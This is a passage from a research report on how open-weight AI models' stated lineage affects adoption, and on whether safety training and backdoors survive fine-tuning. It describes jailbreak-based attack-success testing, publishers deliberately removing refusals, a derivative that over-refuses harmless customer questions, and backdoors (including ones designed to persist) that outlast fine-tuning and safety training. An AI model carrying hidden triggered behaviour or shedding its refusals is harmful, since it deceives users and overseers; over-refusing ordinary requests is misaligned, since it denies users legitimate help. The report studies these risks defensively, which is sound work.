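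The experiment is still a reason to be cautious about the large falls in the survey. People who say they would stop using a model for schoolwork may keep using it if it is convenient and its answers seem good. But being persuaded in a short debate is a much smaller commitment than letting a model write to an insurer's customers, and people might weigh the model's origin more carefully when they have more to lose.

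The gap between trust and reliance is a security concern because a user who feels uneasy about a model's origin may be no better protected against its arguments than one who feels comfortable. Liu and colleagues conclude that labels and transparency rules may offer weak protection against foreign influence through chatbots. Supporters of disclosure could reply that labels influence an earlier decision, whether to use a model at all. The experiment could not test this because the researchers assigned each participant a chatbot. Anonymous launches, in which people try a model before learning who made it, offer one way to study that decision.

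Surveys of real products find larger national differences in stated trust, but these are harder to interpret. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 Chinese users about DeepSeek and ChatGPT. Users who trusted institutions more reported warmer feelings towards domestic models, and the domestic advantage was weaker among users who trusted institutions less. But DeepSeek and ChatGPT differ in much more than nationality, and the survey did not observe how people used either one.

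People also care about who makes a claim. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 practitioners, most of them with hands-on experience of building AI systems, about labels that described a model's accuracy and resource use and were modelled on the EU's energy ratings. One interviewee called the labels very consumer-friendly, "if what it says is true". The interviewees' trust depended mainly on how usable the labels were and how credible the issuer was, although they disagreed about whether developers should certify their own models. Among the earlier experiments on AI trust labels that Fischer and colleagues review, one found that labels increased trust and another found no increase.

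Telling users that humans have checked a tool's output may have a similar effect. In *Ties of Trust*, Paraschou, Karamanidis and colleagues (2025) had 29 people use a tool that analysed political speeches with ChatGPT, and told some of them that humans had validated part of its output. They report that human involvement increased trust. The sample was small and mostly students, and the claim was about the tool's results rather than its origin.

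None of these studies offered developers the same model with different claimed base models, or with and without a safety label, and recorded which version they chose. That experiment would come closest to the situation of the insurer, whose engineers read one line on a model card and downloaded the files. They never debated with the model or asked who had made it.

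## How statements about origin affect which models are adopted

Several things on the model's page could have influenced the insurer's engineers when they chose it, including its stated ancestor, download count, test results and publisher's name. Interviews with developers give some idea of which matter most.

### How developers choose a model

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 Hugging Face users for 30 to 45 minutes each. They had contacted the 50 most prolific contributors among the site's paying users and the 50 most prolific among the rest. The participants described a similar routine of deciding whether an existing model would do, looking for candidates suited to the task, then fine-tuning and testing a few before using one.

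Almost all of them stressed popularity, and most used it to choose between models because they saw it as a sign of the community's trust. They also often chose models from leading technology companies such as Google and Meta, expecting clean training data and easy fine-tuning. The publisher's name therefore affected their choices, which is different from being affected by the name of a model's ancestor.

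The team asked about ancestry as part of provenance, which it defined as "a measure of model lineage or traceability". The details that more than one participant wanted were about datasets, performance, architecture and training logs, and did not include the parent model. Two participants, however, wanted the logs to see how a developer had produced a model, which is close to asking about lineage.

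Ten of the 12 participants complained that model pages lacked details, and nine said that actual performance often differed from what the publisher claimed. Only three mentioned security or privacy. The participants routinely tested a few candidates, which would catch many false performance claims but could easily miss a false claim about the base model, because a model built on a different base may still do the job well.

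Their trust in well-known publishers also had a weak basis. Of 6,243 organisations on the site, only 199 (3.2%) had verified their identity by showing that they controlled a web domain. If a famous ancestor's name attracts early downloads, later visitors may also take the download count as approval of a model that nobody has checked. The interviews did not test whether this happens.

Twelve prolific uploaders are not a representative sample of the companies that use open-weight models. The team stopped recruiting because no new themes appeared after seven interviews, but this shows only that experienced users gave similar answers. The team's copy of Hugging Face from August 2022 also contained only about 63,000 models, compared with 2.9 million on the site in July 2026, so today's users may depend more on filters, rankings and familiar names to narrow their choices.

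### Whether model cards increase downloads

Models with cards receive far more downloads than models without them. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. The 32,111 models with cards (43%) accounted for 90.5% of downloads, or about thirteen times as many downloads per model as those without. But developers may be more likely to write cards for models that are already popular. Models can also be popular without a card. Jiang and colleagues found that the ninth most downloaded model on the site, a version of SpanBERT, had no card and 6.9 million downloads a month.

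To test whether cards themselves affect downloads, Liang and colleagues ran a field experiment on 42 of the site's 5,000 most downloaded models, each of which had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee on the team wrote new cards averaging about 600 words. The team published 26 of them in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. They then measured the change in average weekly downloads between the three weeks before and the three weeks after, and compared it with the change for 92 similar models whose cards they had not edited.

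For the 16 later models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. For the 26 earlier models, they rose by 2.2%, slightly less than the 2.4% rise in the comparison group. The average increase across all 42 models was about 12%, but only the later models showed an effect.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier group. This explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models were subject to the same holiday. Chance is at least as good an explanation, since a few models with unusual growth could move the average of a group of 16.

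Even a clear result would not have shown the effect of lineage alone, because the new cards added information on many subjects at once. Readers could have been responding to a model's ancestry, its instructions for use or just the look of a well-kept page. The experiment also did not include cards with false information. Downloads are a rough measure of adoption, because a download may come from someone trying a model once or from an existing system fetching the same files again.

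Some model cards use lineage to warn readers. Liang and colleagues quote one that said the model might share the biases of BERT, the Google language model it was built on. Few readers would have seen such a warning, since only 17.4% of the cards had a section on limitations.

Newer research on documentation has not filled the gap. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 Hugging Face cards for eleven kinds of information, including architecture, licence, training data and safety evaluation. More than 90% of the cards described the architecture. The list has no separate category for the base model, so a card could do well on this checklist without naming it.

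### Composer 2

When Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) gave prices and test scores but named no base model. The post credited the model's improvement to the company's "first continued pretraining run", a further round of broad training on top of an existing model, which it said provided "a far stronger base" for the next stage. A specialist might have asked which existing model Cursor had used, but a customer could easily have assumed it was one of Cursor's own, especially as the post's score table compared Composer 2 only with Composer 1 and 1.5. VentureBeat repeated Cursor's explanation when it covered the launch.

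Within hours, a developer had found Kimi's name in the product's network traffic. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, users pressed Cursor for an explanation, and the company confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5. On 20 March, Lee Robinson, its vice-president of developer education, posted that he estimated the base accounted for a quarter of the computing. Dataconomy (2026) reports that he also said Cursor was following the licence, and that co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

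Moonshot confirmed the same day that its model was the base. Its statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), said that Fireworks AI hosted the model under an authorised arrangement. Both companies had therefore identified the base model, but only Cursor had stated how the computing was divided. Its figure would mean that Cursor had used about three times as much computing on the model as Moonshot had, and customers had no confirmation of it from Moonshot.

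Willison had noticed an earlier omission when Cursor released the original Composer without saying whether it was built on an open-weight model. Asked directly, Cursor researcher Sasha Rush said that the team's main focus was on later training. The company became more open after the Composer 2 episode. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush named Kimi K2.5 as the base and thanked the team behind it. On 6 April, the original launch post still did not mention Kimi, though it referred to the technical report.

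In May, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* stated that the new version had the same base. None of these posts gives usage figures, so they cannot show whether customers left or joined because of the disclosure. Prices are indirect evidence. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. The standard version of Composer 2.5 cost the same as that of Composer 2, at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. The price of the faster, default version doubled from $1.50 and $7.50 to $3.00 and $15.00.

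Cursor kept Kimi as its base, advertised it and raised a price, so it probably had not lost many customers over Kimi. But Composer 2.5 was also a stronger product. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, it ranked third on an independent index of coding agents and second on cost per task. Cursor also doubled customers' usage allowance for the first week. Some customers may have disliked the Chinese base but stayed because the product was good value.

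Daily usage figures might not settle the question either, because customers had almost no time to use Composer 2 before its origin became public. Any reaction to the disclosure would be mixed up with the usual rush to try a new product.

### Attribution clauses in the Kimi licences

A licence can require a company to make a lineage claim. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 under the permissive MIT licence with one addition. Any commercial product or service that uses the model or a derivative must prominently display "Kimi K2" in its interface if it has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A comment in the forum thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model* quotes the same clause for K2.5, with only the name changed.

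The revenue threshold is equivalent to $240 million a year for a product with steady sales. If Cursor exceeded it, the clause as quoted would have required the words "Kimi K2.5" on the product's interface, with no exception for models used through a hosting company. Omitting the words would not by itself establish a breach, because a copyright owner can agree different terms with a particular customer, and Moonshot said it had authorised the arrangement. The public statements did not give the terms of that arrangement, so an outsider cannot tell from the standard licence what Cursor was required to do.

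For Kimi K3, Moonshot AI kept the display rule with the same two thresholds and added a condition for companies that sell access to language models as a service. Such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. Ordinary products that include a model as one feature do not count as selling access. The display rule also uses a $20 million threshold, but applies it to one product in a single month.

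The K3 licence also exempts internal use and any use through Moonshot's own products or its certified hosting partners. The exemption for partners makes the clause less informative for customers, because products built on the same model can be labelled differently. A product with 200 million users would have to display Kimi's name if its owner ran the weights itself, but not if the owner used the same model through a certified partner.

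The exemption for internal use ends when a company makes the model's outputs available to third parties. If the insurer's mislabelled model descended from Kimi K3, using it to draft replies to customers would probably fall outside the exemption. Whether the display rule then applied would depend on the revenue of the insurance product that used the model. The engineers would have no reason to check whether the rule applied while they believed the model had a different parent.

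In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Stef asked a mailing list on open-source licensing about the K2 version of the display rule and reported that some people considered it an extra restriction incompatible with the accepted definition of open source. A developer who agrees might avoid Kimi altogether, so a rule meant to credit the original developer can also affect adoption.

### Tenet

Harvey, which sells software to law firms, named its base model from the start. Its *Tenet Research Preview* describes the model as "a Kimi K3 base" that Harvey trained further with Fireworks AI, which named the same base in its own account. Harvey also named the Chinese models used in three related experiments, GLM-5.2 in two and Qwen3.8-27B in the third.

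Naming the base model helped Harvey make its case, because it could not otherwise have presented its main result, Tenet's improvement over Kimi K3. Harvey had also trained Tenet as a LoRA adapter of rank 64 and left Kimi's original weights frozen, so a law firm that knew the base model would know where nearly all of Tenet's weights came from.

Harvey says it builds on open-weight models for their performance and cost, and does not present Kimi's origin as an advantage. Its test results call for some caution because Harvey created the benchmark, although it kept the test tasks separate from the training tasks. Tenet nearly doubled Kimi K3's score with a gain of nine percentage points, which implies that K3 scored roughly 10%. Yet Moonshot AI cites an evaluation by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, in which K3 fully completed 26.7% of the tasks. Harvey says outside testers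 used different software and a different model to grade the answers. A customer comparing published scores could easily mistake these differences in method for differences between models.

The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* stressed that a company backed by OpenAI had used Chinese weights for confidential client work. Harvey describes the model, Tenet, more cautiously as a research preview and says that it still has to bring the work into production. Tenet's launch on 20 August therefore shows that a company serving a cautious profession was willing to disclose a Chinese base model, but not whether law firms will accept one.

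### Hunter Alpha and Ox Alpha

Some developers withhold even their own names at launch. OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to models from many companies, lists anonymous "stealth models" so that developers can collect feedback before an official release. Hunter Alpha appeared there on 11 March 2026, free of charge and with no developer named. It had processed more than 160 billion tokens by the following Sunday, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The total had passed one trillion by the time Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, identified the model as an early version of its MiMo-V2-Pro, according to Particle.news' *Xiaomi Names Hunter Alpha as MiMo‑V2‑Pro Test Build After Week of Speculation*.

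This is strong evidence that many users, or at least some very heavy ones, will try a model without a confirmed origin. The token count does not show how many people were involved, because Hunter Alpha could take in about a million tokens per request. A million such requests would total a trillion tokens, and automated coding tools can make requests all day.

Many users suspected that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's awaited V4 model, and some may have tried it for that reason. Xiaomi had actually built it, with a team whose head had previously worked at DeepSeek. The mistaken belief may have contributed to Hunter Alpha's popularity, even though Xiaomi had not claimed that the model came from DeepSeek.

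Ox Alpha followed on 20 August, free for a week and aimed mainly at coding. According to tbreak, most guesses about its maker pointed to China, and Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe, called the model "very impressive". Collison had a commercial interest, since Stripe was buying OpenRouter. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* page now identifies the model as GLM-5.3-Flash from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

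The model's anonymity made it easier for other people to use its name. A Hugging Face page called *ox-alpha* (2026) was presented as the page of an experimental test model that its creators were still evaluating. It listed the same OpenRouter identifier as the real model, but nobody had verified a connection between the two. Another user, procrastiness (2026), reserved a page titled *Ox Alpha* for a compressed copy but uploaded no weights. That page included a warning not to download files labeled as Ox Alpha unless visitors could verify where they came from. Attackers could exploit curiosity about an anonymous model by offering malicious files as its weights.

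Users of the two services also accepted different risks with their data. OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* page stated that the provider logged all prompts and answers and might use them to improve the model. Ox Alpha's provider also kept prompts and answers, but not for training. A user who would have refused to send company code to Xiaomi could stop once Xiaomi identified itself, but Xiaomi already had whatever the user had sent.

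### Price, free access and benchmark scores

The four products differed in much more than what their sellers said about origin.

| Model | Origin stated at launch | Terms of access | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | No base model named | Paid, with prices well below some rivals' | No figures before or after the disclosure |
| Tenet | Kimi K3 named as the base | Research preview | No production use reported at launch |
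| Hunter Alpha | No developer named | Free | More than one trillion tokens |
| Ox Alpha | No developer named | Free for a week | Public praise |

Hunter Alpha's trillion tokens do not show that origin is unimportant to users, because the model was free, could handle very long inputs and had the appeal of a mystery. Free access also attracts people who want to experiment, and they may have little in common with a company choosing a model for its customers. Someone might test an anonymous model on a toy project and still insist on knowing its full lineage before using it to answer insurance claims.

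Comparing usage before and after Xiaomi said it had made Hunter Alpha would not isolate the effect of origin either. OpenRouter now sends visitors from Hunter Alpha's page to the official MiMo-V2-Pro, so traffic to the old model could fall simply because users moved to the new one. If users left both, they might have objected to Xiaomi, to the price or to the loss of a free service.

Composer 2 and Tenet are just as hard to compare. Cursor sells a coding product that programmers can judge within minutes, whereas a law firm has duties of confidentiality and may take months to approve new software. Even if both companies published their customer numbers, a difference between them would be weak evidence about the value of naming Kimi.

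These cases show that a model can be adopted even when its origin isn't stated. They are consistent with the label experiment described earlier, in which people who trusted a chatbot slightly less because it was labeled as Chinese were persuaded about as much as everyone else. But they don't show whether naming an ancestor helps a model when its rivals have similar prices and performance, as is the case for most derivatives on Hugging Face.

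A small change to Liang and colleagues' design could answer this. Hugging Face could take several thousand derivatives whose cards omit the base model, confirm the base model of each, and add it to the cards of a randomly chosen half. Since the rest of the page would stay the same, a difference in downloads would measure the effect of the lineage claim, including any downloads by people who found the model by searching for its base model. Researchers could then ask a sample of each model's downloaders whether they had used it. The experiment would measure the advantage that a false claim could exploit, without requiring anyone to publish one.

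## Whether a base model's safety training survives in its descendants

Even with an accurate label, the insurer's engineers would have been assuming that fine-tuning had left the base model's safety training in place.

### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches a language model to continue text. The resulting model does not reliably follow instructions and has not learned to refuse harmful ones. Developers then teach it to do both with example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal.

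Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, measured how much the refusal examples contribute. After they trained Meta's raw Llama-2-7B model on 52,000 ordinary conversations, its harmfulness score was 63.33% (lower is safer). When they also trained it on the answers Meta's chat model gives to 7,774 harmful prompts, the score fell to 3.33%. With only 1,000 of those answers, it was still about 21%.

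A few thousand examples can therefore change a model's behaviour dramatically, but the change may be shallow. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety training after pretraining uses comparatively little data and often alters the weights only modestly. Other researchers have found that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of the answer. If so, a model that has learned to open with an apology may have little else to prevent harmful answers once later training teaches it to answer straight away.

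### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

The best-known early evidence is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). According to Fraser and colleagues, the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average, although neither collection was meant to teach anything harmful.

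Fraser and colleagues tested whether the damage came from the new material or from retraining itself. They kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones written by their Llama model. The model was much less harmful after training on its own answers than after training on the original ones, and with the Dolly questions it became slightly safer after the first pass through the data. The procedure was the same in both cases, so most of the damage seems to come from learning unfamiliar content or formats.

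Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights during harmless training. They first trained a copy of a model on harmful answers and subtracted the original weights θ₀, which gave them a "danger direction" V. At each step t of the harmless training, they then measured how far the weights θₜ had moved in that direction:

p(t) = ⟨θₜ − θ₀, V/‖V‖⟩

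In one run, researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples. As p rose from 0 to about 6, the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. A developer who tested the model early in the run would have found little damage and might have assumed that more of the same training was safe.

The name "danger direction" may be an overstatement. The team created the direction by training a model to answer harmful requests, so it may partly represent a general habit of answering whatever the user asks, which models also learn from Dolly. That would make the overlap less surprising, but the model would still have lost just as much safety.

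### How much safety derivatives lose

In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight models and one public derivative of each. They sent every model 1,000 harmful requests written as jailbreaks, which disguise a request, for instance as role play, to get past a model's refusals. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils.

| Base model | Derivative's speciality | Base | Derivative |
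|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Russian | 40.5% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical consultation | 54.2% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Financial reasoning | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Role play | 58.1% | 74.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | Reasoning and science | 25.7% | 58.0% |
| Phi-4 | Clinical medicine | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| gemma-2b-it | Japanese | 22.0% | 26.3% |
| gemma-7b-it | Korean | 34.0% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.1% | 70.7% |
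| Qwen3-14B | Mathematics | 50.9% | 61.1% |
| Average | | 44.5% | 53.8% |

Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the average base model fulfilled 445 and the average derivative 538. The number of unfulfilled requests therefore fell by about a sixth, from 555 to 462. Phi-4-mini and its derivative account for more than a third of the total increase in fulfilled requests. Without that pair, the average increase is 6.8 percentage points instead of 9.3. The Russian derivative of Llama-3.2-1B was safer than its base model.

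The base models' safety training was already weak. Even if the insurer's label had truthfully named Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, it would not have shown that the engineers' model was safe, because Qwen2.5-7B fulfilled 694 of the 1,000 requests before anyone fine-tuned it.

Knowing the base model would still have given buyers some information about a derivative's vulnerability. Models with vulnerable parents were usually vulnerable themselves, and the correlation between the parents' and derivatives' figures is about 0.82. The Japanese derivative of gemma-2b-it, at 26.3%, was far more resistant than the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B. The base models ranged from 22.0% to 69.4%, a much wider gap than the average effect of fine-tuning, so a label that names the wrong base could mislead a buyer more than a true label that omits the fine-tuning. However, the sample is small, with ten pairs and only one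 derivative per base model.

The developers of these derivatives used different data and methods, so it is hard to say why some lost more safety than others. In a more controlled experiment, Wang, Kou and colleagues (*SafeGene*, 2026) fine-tuned five models on each of four tasks, using 9,000 training examples each time. The tasks were sorting news stories, judging whether a text is positive or negative, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions.

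Across three sets of harmful requests, the average attack success rate rose from 32.21% to 39.91% after fine-tuning. Average accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks was 90.06%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have considered the fine-tuning successful. The effect varied widely by model and task. Qwen2.5-1.5B's attack success rate rose from 41.0% to 60.0% after it was trained to classify news. GLM-4-9B's average barely changed, from 23.1% to 23.7%, and Llama-3-8B became slightly safer after training on yes-or-no questions.

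### How far to rely on one safety test

Even if the publisher of the insurer's model had tested the derivative and printed the result on its card, that result could have depended heavily on chance. Fraser and colleagues trained 150 versions of two small models, often changing only the random seed (the number that sets the chance elements of training), and tested them on 440 harmful requests. After four passes through Dolly, the same Llama recipe could produce a model that fulfilled 73% of the requests or one that fulfilled 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. That gap is almost as large as the average increase in the NeST experiment.

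Averaging over ten models reduces some of this random variation, but a buyer choosing one model usually has just one score. The publisher could report the lower figure without knowing that another run would have produced a worse one. The settings used to generate answers also affect the score. When the team allowed more randomness in the wording, the Llama models became more harmful on average, but the Mistral models did not.

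The absolute scores in this experiment are somewhat hard to interpret because the paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned but links to the raw versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. If the team used those versions, some of the increase in harmful answers may come from the models learning to follow instructions rather than losing safety training. The variation between seeds is a problem either way.

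The choice of judge, usually another language model that decides whether an answer is harmful, can matter even more than the seed. When Behrouzi and colleagues switched judges, the average attack success rate against their ten base models fell from 44.5% to 17.0%. Phi-4-mini's rate rose from 25.7% to 48.6% when they kept the judge but used a different set of jailbreaks.

The gap between judges was even larger in the SafeGene experiment. The main judge found that the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B fulfilled about 43% of harmful requests. A second judge counted only 80 successful attacks in a sample of 2,400, or about 3%, compared with 56 for the original model. Both judges found that fine-tuning had made the model less safe, but the main judge's results suggest a serious problem and the second judge's a fairly minor one.

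A model can also comply with a harmful request without giving a harmful answer. Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults, and the judge marked both as compliant. One wrote a harmless sentence about the economy, which scored 0.04 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, while the other wrote a list of abuse that scored 0.90.

Scores on the base model's and the derivative's cards are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same requests, judge and settings. The insurer would learn more by testing both models itself, several times and under the same conditions. To do that, it has to know which model is the real parent.

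### What model cards disclose about safety

Few publishers of derivatives give readers any safety information to check. For *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) collected 2,688 derivatives of four models from Hugging Face in January 2026. The four models, from Meta, Alibaba, Google and DeepSeek, each had between one and two billion weights. The researchers kept 1,298 model cards that contained words related to fine-tuning or safety, then had a language model judge whether each card explicitly documented any safety-related aim or measure.

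Only 147 derivatives, or 5.5%, had cards that addressed safety. The judge found that 1,067 cards described the task and 1,060 the training method, so publishers were about seven times as likely to describe either one as to address safety. The share was lowest for DeepSeek's model, at 10 of 549 derivatives (1.8%). It was higher for a larger Llama model with eight billion weights, at 324 of 3,353 (9.7%).

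Even fewer than 147 cards offer reassurance, because the judge also counted cards that document a loss of safety. Some publishers deliberately remove a model's refusals and say so on the card. This disclosure is useful to a careful reader, but a search for cards with safety information would return these models alongside those whose makers had tried to preserve safety.

Han and Takahashi also tested a selection of derivatives and found that the models' cards were a poor guide to the results. One Llama derivative was trained on a safety dataset from Nvidia, and its card documented content safety. It scored 14.2 points lower than Meta's instruction-trained model at resisting harmful requests and 29.9 points lower at refusing to help with cyberattacks. A Russian derivative with no safety note on its card scored 6.2 points higher than Meta's model at resisting harmful requests. The same Russian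 model was also an exception in the NeST experiment, run by a separate team, where it had become safer.

The paper gives an average safety loss of 4.9 points for eight models in the Llama group. One of them, the raw Llama-3.2-1B, is an ancestor of the instruction-trained model and never had that model's safety training. Without the raw model, the average loss is 3.1 points. The researchers chose the models by hand to cover a wide range, so neither figure is an estimate for Hugging Face as a whole.

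A model that scores higher on safety can also refuse more harmless requests. One derivative of Qwen3-1.7B, trained to use software tools, scored 18.5 points higher than the original on resisting harmful requests but 29.7 points lower on accepting harmless ones. An insurer using such a model might find that it rarely gives dangerous answers but often refuses customers' ordinary questions.

### When safety lasts longer

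Hsiung and colleagues suspected that a model loses its refusals most easily when later training data resemble the examples that taught it to refuse. They trained separate models on 5,000 safety examples that were either similar or dissimilar to a planned fine-tuning task, then fine-tuned the models on that task. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model trained on similar safety examples had a harmfulness score of 44.67%, compared with 39.67% for the model trained on dissimilar ones.

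The gap was larger when the team added safety examples to the Alpaca data, at 3% of the total. The scores were then 27.67% and 17.33%, which matches the paper's main result of "up to 10.33%". But the pattern was not consistent. When the researchers fine-tuned on deliberately harmful examples without any defence, the model with dissimilar safety data did slightly worse. With smaller safety sets of 1,000 examples, a random selection did worse on Alpaca than either the similar or the dissimilar one.

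Mixing in safety examples had a clearer benefit. For the model trained on all 7,774 refusals, adding them lowered the score after training on Alpaca from 32.33% to 21.67%. The maker of a derivative can add such examples, but the base model's developer chooses the original safety data, usually without knowing what others will later train the model to do.

Some fine-tuning services appear to add their own safety protections. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's website, the model became less harmful, and the log recorded a safety evaluation. They could not tell what OpenAI had done. People who download open weights and fine-tune them on their own computers don't get this protection.

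A more ambitious approach is to introduce safety during pretraining. Shang and colleagues studied SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights. Before pretraining it on web pages, its developers rewrote moderately unsafe pages in safer terms and turned the worst into refusals or educational articles. Shang's team compared SafeLM with SmolLM2, a standard model of the same size, after both received the same later safety training. They then fine-tuned both on school mathematics problems.

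SafeLM's average attack success rate rose from 0.16% to 0.80%, while SmolLM2's rose from 2.58% to 14.16%. Safety from pretraining therefore lasted much better, but SafeLM was also a far weaker model. It averaged 27.42% on four tests of general ability, compared with 48.00% for SmolLM2. On two of them, multiple-choice tests with four and five options, it scored 26.56% and 21.13%, hardly better than guessing. Part of its apparent safety might be an inability to give useful answers to harmful requests.

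The main experiment makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation. SmolLM2 generated responses to safety prompts, and SafeLM, the teacher, supplied the probabilities it would have given to each next word. After this form of distillation, SmolLM2 kept its general ability, with an average score of 48.20%. After the mathematics training, attacks on it succeeded 5.16% of the time, compared with 14.16% when it had received ordinary safety training instead. A teacher whose safety came only from later training gave no such benefit.

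Larger students from the Llama family gained less. After the mathematics training, Llama-3-8B had a rate of 11.86% with distilled safety and 16.66% without it. The distilled SmolLM2 also lost its advantage when at least a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful. All these results depend on a single teacher, because few safety-pretrained models exist.

Hugging Face has no category for distillation, so the base-model entry for a distilled Llama student would probably name only Llama. Readers would not learn why the model was safer than other models built on the same base.

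### Repairs after fine-tuning

Developers can also restore refusals after fine-tuning. The NeST method looks for neurons, individual units in the network, that respond more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. It then trains a small adjustment for each group of similar neurons and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. When Behrouzi and colleagues applied this to their ten derivatives, the average attack success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.8%, and no model's rate stayed above 1.6%.

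In the base models, the repair lowered average accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 60.9% to 57.2%. These models refused only 0.9% of harmless requests afterwards. The results apply only to attackers who can do nothing but send prompts, since anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away again.

The SafeGene method stores safety in a reusable adapter. The developer weakens the safety of one copy of a model, trains an adapter to restore it, and later adds that adapter to fine-tuned versions, adjusting its strength in each layer. In the experiment with five models, this lowered the average attack success rate from 39.91% to 28.44%, below the original 32.21%, while task accuracy stayed at about 90%. Wang and colleagues also compared SafeGene with three earlier methods on Qwen2.5-7B. On two of the test sets, fine-tuning had raised the attack success rate from 35.4% to 47.5%. The earlier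 methods reduced it to between 36.8% and 40.6%, and SafeGene to 33.8%. The team ran the earlier methods with their default settings, so more careful tuning might narrow the difference.

Han and Takahashi calculated a single refusal direction from the instruction-trained base model and strengthened it in the derivatives' weights, without further training. In the Llama group, the safety score rose by about 8.5 points on average, more than it had fallen during fine-tuning. In the Qwen group, stronger refusals of harmful requests came with larger losses in general ability or more refusals of harmless requests.

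As tested, all of these repairs reuse something from the base model: the positions of its neurons, an adapter built for its family, or its refusal direction. Han and Takahashi found that the refusal directions of their Llama and Qwen models were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about −0.05, where 1 would mean identical directions. A patch made for the wrong parent would therefore probably do little good. If the real and claimed parents shared an architecture, the patch might still load without an error, and the insurer's engineers would believe they had repaired their model until they tested it again.

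## Whether flaws and hidden behaviour pass from a base model to its descendants

The insurer's engineers could retest their model, find that it reliably refuses harmful requests, and still not know whether it has a backdoor, because their questions would probably not contain the trigger. A backdoor is part of the weights, unlike malicious code shipped with a model, so anyone who copies the weights copies the backdoor.

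### Why a backdoor can outlast refusals

Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour mainly in situations that the fine-tuning data cover. Training on ordinary questions and answers can weaken refusals, but if a backdoor's trigger is a phrase that never appears in the data, no example teaches the model to respond to it differently. The training can still damage the backdoor by accident, because the same weights contribute to many behaviours.

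Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, describe BadNets, an early demonstration from 2017 in which an image classifier misread stop signs when a yellow square was present. Gu and colleagues, who built BadNets, also found that a backdoor persisted after they retrained a network for another task. Anyone who adapts a downloaded model faces a similar risk.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove backdoors that made a language model write insecure code. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), the backdoors remained active after training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Training a model to behave well in general therefore does not guarantee that it will behave well when a backdoor's trigger appears.

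### Backdoors after fine-tuning

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted four types of backdoor in three small models, hiding them in the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. They then fine-tuned the models as an unsuspecting user might, starting with a clean-up stage on harmless examples of that task, followed by training on programming and mathematics mixed with more of the harmless examples. The table shows how often the trigger worked in the two larger models.

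| Type of backdoor | Qwen2.5-1.5B at release | After clean-up | After new tasks | Llama-3.2-1B at release | After clean-up | After new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fixed trigger | 46% | 0% | 0% | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Trigger tuned for strength | 100% | 4% | 17% | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Direct edit of the weights | 53% | 54% | 52% | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Designed to persist | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

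Fine-tuning removed almost all of the simple backdoor from these two models, but in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the trigger still worked 70% of the time afterwards. The direct edit hardly faded, but it had worked only about half the time at first. The backdoor that the team designed to persist was as effective after fine-tuning as before.

That last result depends partly on what the user does. When the team left the harmless sentiment examples out of the second stage, the persistent backdoor in Qwen2.5-1.5B worked only 67% of the time. The model's accuracy at judging sentiment was also lower, at about 81% compared with 88% when the examples were included. A developer who tries to preserve a model's existing abilities may therefore also keep a backdoor.

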